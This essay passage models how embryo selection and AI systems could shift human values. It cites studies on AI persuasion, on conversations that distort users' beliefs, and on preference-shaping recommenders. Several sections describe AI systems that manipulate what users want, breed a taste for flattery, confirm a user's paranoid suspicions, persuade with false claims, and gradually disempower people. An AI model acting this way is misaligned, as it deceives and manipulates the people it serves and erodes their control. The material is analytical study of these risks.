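How far could parents shift a value by choosing embryos? Suppose a genetic score explains 2 per cent of the variation in how devout people are. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement. The method comes from Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, who modelled selection for height and IQ. Full siblings' scores vary only half as much as those of the whole population, when measured by variance, so the embryos of one couple differ by

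√(0.02/2) = 0.1

standard deviations of devoutness for each standard deviation of their scores. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the top embryo of ten therefore raises the average child's devoutness by 1.54 × 0.1, or about 0.15 standard deviations.

A couple would hardly notice this. A random couple who chose the embryo with the top score would still have a 44 per cent chance of a child less devout than average. Even for height, which scores predict much better, the child with the top score grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of the large families studied, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*.

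But the gains can add up over generations. *Sibling variation in polygenic traits and DNA recombination mapping* found that embryos' scores for diabetes risk cluster around the average of their parents' scores, as standard genetics predicts, so each generation would start from where the last one finished. If every couple chose in the same direction for 12 generations, or about 300 years, average devoutness would rise by about 1.8 standard deviations, to a level above that of about 96 per cent of people today.

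Much depends on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Total shift after 12 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Five embryos instead of ten | 1.4 |
| Parents give equal weight to five unrelated traits | 0.8 |
| One couple in ten takes part | 0.2 |
| Half choose more devout children and half less | 0 |
| The score explains 16 per cent of the variation | 5.2 |

One cycle of IVF typically produces five embryos, according to Karavani and colleagues, and fewer for older mothers. Parents who have paid for the DNA test would probably look at several traits, since this costs nothing extra. If half of couples select for a trait and half select against it, the average stays the same, but people may become more divided.

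The score may also work less well than it appears. Part of a score's success comes from predicting people's ancestry or the homes their parents provided, which siblings share. A score that works today may also fail later. PsyPost's *How childhood class alters the genetic pathways of political ideology* reports the researcher Ahlskog's finding that the link between Swedish twins' genetic scores for cognitive performance and their views on taxes and welfare depended on the class they had grown up in. If class can alter the link, three centuries of social change could alter it much more, or reverse it. Selection would also use up some of the genetic variation it relies on.

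Better polygenic scores would have the opposite effect. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint linked to Herasight, reports a score that explains about 16 per cent of the variation in a test of reasoning, compared with 4 per cent for the score Karavani and colleagues used. Attitudes will not necessarily follow. The model stops being believable at the 5.2 in the table, because only about one person in ten million is now that far above average.

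Culture can change values faster than embryo selection can. The share of Australians who prize obedience in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent within a few decades. If people's attachment to obedience follows a bell curve, that was a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, which universal embryo selection would take four generations to match. So selection's speed matters less than how steadily it could push values in one direction.

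### Habermas and the designed child

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) that a person whose parents designed her genes cannot see herself as the sole author of her life. A teenager can ask her parents to justify how they raised her and can reject their religion, but she can't reject her genes in the same way. Her parents made a decision about her before she existed, and she could never make the same kind of decision about them. Habermas thought this would damage the equality between free people. He made an exception for preventing serious diseases, where parents can reasonably assume the child would agree.

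The usual reply to Habermas is that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. Every child gets a random mixture of their parents' DNA, and then a language, a home and often a religion. Habermas can answer that nobody intends a random mixture of genes, whereas a devout woman who learns that her parents selected her for devoutness has a reason to wonder whether her faith is her own project or theirs. On the figures above, though, their choice of embryo would account for very little of her faith, and a childhood of weekly services would probably account for more. His worry would be much stronger if parents could design dispositions precisely.

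Habermas is mainly concerned with a person's control over her own life. Even if the reply to him succeeds, and a genetically designed person is as free as anyone else, the question of who has collective control remains open. When parents choose their children's genes, the parents' wants determine dispositions in the next generation that would otherwise depend on how genes combined by chance.

### Moral change could stop without a dictator

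C. S. Lewis feared that planners in one age would shape all later ages. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes how something similar could happen without planners. He starts with a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck that science advances one funeral at a time, because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works this way too, it needs new people whose elders haven't pushed them too hard towards the prevailing morality. Parents who could choose their children's values would choose values they thought were good. Even if each family acted out of love, together they would make the moral opinions of their time permanent.

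MacAskill expects most of the beings people create after artificial general intelligence arrives to be AI systems, whose preferences their makers can choose. He thinks that with advanced enough technology, parents could probably choose their biological children's preferences too.

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. At present they can change what they want only crudely, by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that this will be easiest for digital people, whose minds are software. A religious zealot could then make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind. A party loyalist could prove her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might be pressured to do something similar, such as making themselves permanently abhor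 views their community finds repugnant. Some preferences would last because they include a desire to keep them. For example, someone who chooses to want to obey a certain teacher, and to want to go on wanting it, is unlikely ever to undo the choice.

Such choices could have a large effect even if few people make them each year. Suppose people no longer die of old age, and every year 1 per cent of those who still have an open mind about some question close it for good. After 69 years, half of those who started with an open mind would have closed it, and after 300 years 95 per cent would have, even if nobody decided that the debate should end.

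This argument depends on technology that doesn't exist, and on people wanting to use it this way. Many parents would rather have children who think for themselves. Families and communities might also lock in opposing beliefs, which would make their disagreements permanent instead of producing a single morality. But the possibility is especially awkward for the living-generation view, because people who decide everything for themselves could decide never to change their minds.

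### If the heirs approve

Heirs' approval of their design is weak evidence that they are in control, just as Bob's gladness that somebody made him love joy was weak evidence that he was. Their approval does show that the design worked, which for preservationists is some evidence that the parents were in control.

People's approval of a trait their parents selected means more when the trait does not affect how they judge that choice. Children selected for a low risk of heart disease can assess the decision with judgement that the selection did not alter. Selecting for a trait like trust could alter their judgement, so it would be better to ask people without the trait whether they would want it, knowing what it involves. That check is lost once every parent selects for the trait, because no one without it is left to ask.

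It also matters whether later generations could reverse a change in values they disapproved of. If the change came from embryo selection, later parents could undo most of it by selecting in the opposite direction, as long as the relevant genetic variants had not died out. A generation designed never to want to reverse the change would have the same technology but would not choose to use it for that purpose.

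### When descendants stop being human

If people became, on average, 1.8 standard deviations more devout than they are today, they would still clearly be human, since hundreds of millions of living people are already that devout. Descendants who could not have children with unaltered people, lived as software, or never felt grief would be harder to classify. If these changes came gradually, parents might never think of their own children as another species.

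Preservationists hardly care where the boundary between human and non-human lies, because they want today's values to guide the future. In their view, present people could stay in control through a digital mind that faithfully acted on those values, but not through unaltered great-grandchildren who held different ones.

The living-generation view gives control to the humans alive at the time, so it has to define who counts as human. If being human is a matter of biology, a woman who uploads her mind loses her share of control, even if she remembers her childhood. If it is a matter of descent, the view may have to include the AI systems that Hanson calls our descendants. Defenders could drop the species requirement and give control to whoever has to live with the decisions. But the view would then accept a world of AI systems governing themselves, which is the outcome that most people who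 worry about losing human control have in mind.

On the endorsed-change view, human control could continue even through very strange descendants, if earlier people would accept, on reflection, how they came about. It would end if people lost the ability to weigh reasons. For example, a drug that left people looking exactly like us but unable to question what they were told would end human control, because nobody afterwards could endorse or reject anything on reflection.

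Sceptics think no generation so far has controlled the long-run future, so they don't need to say exactly which descendants would count as human. If altered descendants were much better at acting together than people have been, they might be the first to control it, whether or not anyone called them human.

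## How AI systems change what people want

Embryo selection would take generations to shift a value noticeably. AI systems could do it much faster because they influence people who are already alive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. If those conversations change what people want, AI systems could carry out every order they receive while also influencing later orders. Preference shaping, in which a system changes what people want by acting on them, is therefore the hardest case for anyone who equates human control with humans giving the orders.

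*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides what people want into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. An advertisement that makes someone hungry changes only a short-term want. People can also change an opinion, such as whether to build a new road, without changing any of these four.

### From one conversation to a whole culture

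The simplest way for AI systems to change what people want is direct persuasion. Somebody tells an AI system to argue for a conclusion, and it does so, answering objections, with as many people as will listen. This may change only their beliefs at first, but beliefs about who is dangerous or deserves help can eventually change whom people care about.

AI systems can also influence people who only asked for help with a task. Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister and asks an assistant to write a reply. The assistant writes one that is polite but cold, and he sends it because it is ready. Kanwal and Tran describe research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. He may therefore come to think he wanted some distance from her all along.

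Training can lead an AI system to change what people want even if nobody intends it to. For example, engineers might train a recommender system by rewarding it for clicks. If showing a casual viewer more and more football turns him into a devoted fan who clicks more often, the system earns more reward, and training strengthens that behaviour. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' approval may learn to make them like flattery, since people who like flattery are easier to please.

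Finally, AI systems can spread culture that has no human author. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but opinions could circulate in the same way. People might adopt a model's opinion and write it down, and later models would learn it from their writing and repeat it. People and models could then each treat the other's agreement as independent evidence when it isn't.

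### What researchers have measured

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion. The four experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked with a human or AI who argued for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

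| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and the coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

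In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the policy experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. The researchers had not planned this follow-up when they registered the experiments.

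The experiments measured opinions about policy and one small gift, not values, and they don't show what repeated conversations would do. Suppose that each conversation adds 12.9 points and that its effect shrinks at a constant rate, to 15 per cent of its original size after ten months. One conversation every ten months would never move a person's opinion more than about 15 points, while one a month would eventually move it about 74. The 74 is not a forecast, because people would tire of the arguments, but it suggests that the number of conversations could matter more than how persuasive each one is.

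In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to rate the conversations. They looked for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs, lead them to act against their values, or replace their moral judgement with the assistant's. Severe cases of each kind occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. When moderate cases are included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of these risks, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

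Signs of actual harm were less common. About 720 of the 1.5 million conversations showed that a user had adopted distorted beliefs, and about 270 showed that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues detected no case in which the assistant had actually distorted someone's value judgements. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because their method relied on signs such as regret. Someone who has absorbed an assistant's moral outlook will probably regard it as their own and so show no regret.

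In some conversations, users also became more convinced of their beliefs as the assistant kept confirming them. A user who suspected that someone was watching him would ask whether he was crazy. The assistant would tell him that he was being watched, and he would treat its answer as proof and return with a larger suspicion. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion, so training on approval could make such conversations more common. Among conversations that users had rated, the share that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the people leaving ratings may have changed.

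Sharma and colleagues examined only single conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for at most ten months, so neither study can show how values would change from one generation to the next.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system disobeyed anyone or tried to take power. They think economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and in the United States about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. Governments that can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes tend to answer less to their citizens.

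So far, ideologies have been able to spread only through human believers. An ideology that ruined its believers either lost them or left their community to lose out to others. This set a rough limit on how harmful a lasting culture could be.

AI could remove that limit. Firms and governments that replaced people with AI would outcompete those that didn't, and AI systems would come to write, select and recommend most of what people read and watch. An ideology could then keep spreading among AI systems even if it harmed humans. Attempts to fix one institution might also weaken another. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and shared the money among citizens who had lost their jobs, those citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

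One objection is that being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Plantation owners needed the labour of enslaved people and used violence to get it. Many countries support retired people whose labour nobody needs, partly because those people vote. Legal power might therefore protect people after their economic power has gone. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that states extended political rights partly because they needed their citizens' cooperation, and might lose little by withdrawing those rights once they no longer needed it.

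Another objection is that if AI systems obey their owners, the owners can stop them from taking society somewhere nobody wants to go. But the owners may face the same problem as the boats that shared a fishing ground, so the outcome depends on whether they can agree before competition pushes them too far. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

The argument also combines two kinds of loss. Votes, strikes and boycotts let people change institutions on purpose, so losing them would be a loss of control. But when an ideology died out because its followers starved, nobody was directing the change. Sceptics could say that in this second case AI would remove a safeguard rather than a form of control people once had.

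Changing values also make it hard to tell whether people have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. They acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, but reply that we can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare. Such comparisons help us judge whether an outcome is good, but not who controlled it. If AI-made culture taught people to want whatever their institutions provided, those institutions would be perfectly aligned by this definition. To say that people had lost control, we would have to count their earlier wants or object to how they acquired the new ones.

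Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that the process might begin before AI replaces people outright, when people who use AI compete with people who don't. If the users win because they let AI assistants make their decisions, more and more work could reflect values that the people doing it don't hold, even if a person signs every document. Small groups, like Shlegeris's homeschoolers, might resist by using AI to keep outside culture away, but that AI would then choose what they saw.

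### Which preferences should count?

Suppose developers sincerely want an AI system to serve its user, but its actions change what she wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this problem into mathematics. Let θ stand for a person's state of mind, including anything that affects how she judges the system's actions, and let R_θ(a) be the score she would give action a in that state. She begins in state θ₀, is in state θₜ at step t, and ends in state θ_H after H steps. The system could try to maximise any of three totals:

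- by her earlier preferences, the sum of R_θ₀(aₜ)
- by her current preferences at each step, the sum of R_θₜ(aₜ)
- by her later preferences, the sum of R_θ_H(aₜ)

In one of their examples, a recommender can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. A day of conspiracy theories turns him into a believer by the next morning, and a day without them turns him back. He scores each day as follows:

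| His state of mind | Left alone | Shown conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

He starts in his original state, and the system plans for three days. The totals are:

| Preferences that count | Left alone every day | Shown theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 30 | −300 |
| Current, day by day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Later | 30 | 300 |

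If his later preferences count, the system should turn him into a believer, because he will then approve. This is true even if the system plans only one day ahead, since he would end that day scoring it at 100 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a high rating by persuading them.

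Scoring each day by the preferences he has that day leads to the same result, because two happy days as a believer outweigh one bad day. Even if he objected more strongly at the start and scored the first day at −10,000, the system would still do better by converting him as long as it planned at least 113 days ahead.

Counting his earlier preferences protects him here only because he started out with views that most of us share. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him a believer, and if he then lost his belief by chance, it would work to restore it against his wishes at the time. Following earlier preferences can also change a person. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even if he badly wanted to stop.

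The preservation view corresponds to counting earlier preferences. The system that restores the man's lost belief is like the charter in Future 1. Preservationists could say the earlier Derek remains in control, but it would be odd to say that the miserable poet does.

The living-generation view is closer to counting current preferences, since each generation judges its own time. But instead of letting a planner add up everyone's satisfaction, its defenders could tell the system to do what the man wants today and ignore the effects on tomorrow. In the example, the system would then leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues show that this rule can fail too, since clickbait may please someone today but make him enjoy everything he sees later less. And if somebody else had already made the man a believer, a system that obeyed him each day would help keep him one.

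Counting later preferences means asking later people whether they approve of how earlier people shaped them. Someone shaped into a believer approves, and a child whose parents designed her to trust them would too.

Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. She hates exercise until she starts, and then she enjoys it. Many people who would object to converting the man think that the trainer should nudge Diana. But no rule that uses only the scores can recommend both leaving the man alone and nudging Diana.

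They propose a cautious rule: the system may act only in ways that a person would consider at least as good as inaction in every possible state of mind. This protects the man, but it leaves Diana on the sofa. They suggest that the same mathematics could describe a whole society whose preferences change. Over three centuries, almost any action would displease some possible generation, so a system that followed this rule might never do anything important.

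A designer could instead treat one set of preferences as correct, such as the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. Carroll and colleagues include Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in this approach, and point out that somebody has to choose which preferences count as correct. They compare eight rules in all, and find that each either allows influence that people might reasonably object to or forbids too much. But their examples rely on adding up scores from different states of mind, and philosophers dispute whether that makes sense.

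### Telling influence from learning

If we can't distinguish Diana from the man with the conspiracy theories by their scores, we have to look at how each of them changed. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to leave people with values they endorse on reflection, that rest on good information, and that did not come from manipulation. Several tests might help us apply these standards.

One is disclosure. A teacher can usually tell pupils what she is trying to teach without spoiling the lesson, whereas a trick often stops working once the victim knows about it. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Disclosure also reveals little when nobody planned the change. The engineers who built the football recommender could honestly say they were only trying to show people videos they would enjoy.

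Another test is whether the person can reverse the change. The man with the conspiracy theories passes easily, since one day without them would restore his old views, but once he believes them he never asks for that day. Many good changes fail the test. A woman who has learned to read, for example, can't decide to stop understanding the words in front of her. It may be better to ask whether people can still hear opposing views and stop using the system, though they also need a reason to do so.

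A third test is whether the earlier person would have approved. Diana might have signed up for the nudges on a day she felt rested, while the man would have refused, so prior consent separates the two cases well. The test works less well for Derek, who would have agreed to become a poet because he couldn't foresee how it would feel. Children can't give this kind of consent at all. And if a person thinks the decision through with an AI system's help, the system may shape her answer. This was part of Dai's worry about well-meaning AI in his exchange with Christiano.

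It may also help to ask whether different facts would have led to a different change. When someone learns from a good source that a bridge is unsafe, she changes her mind because it is unsafe, and she would have heard otherwise if it were safe. The AI systems in the persuasion experiments do badly on this test, because researchers assigned them a position to argue for and their false claims persuaded people about as well as their true ones. But the test is hard to apply to ultimate values, because people disagree about whether any facts should settle them.

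Researchers could also compare people who use AI with people who don't. This shows whether AI made a difference, but what people want also changes without AI, and not always for better reasons. The comparison will also become harder, because almost everyone who grew up before chatbots will be dead by 2150. To continue it, a society would have to raise some children without AI, and parents would have to decide this before the children could understand what they were missing.
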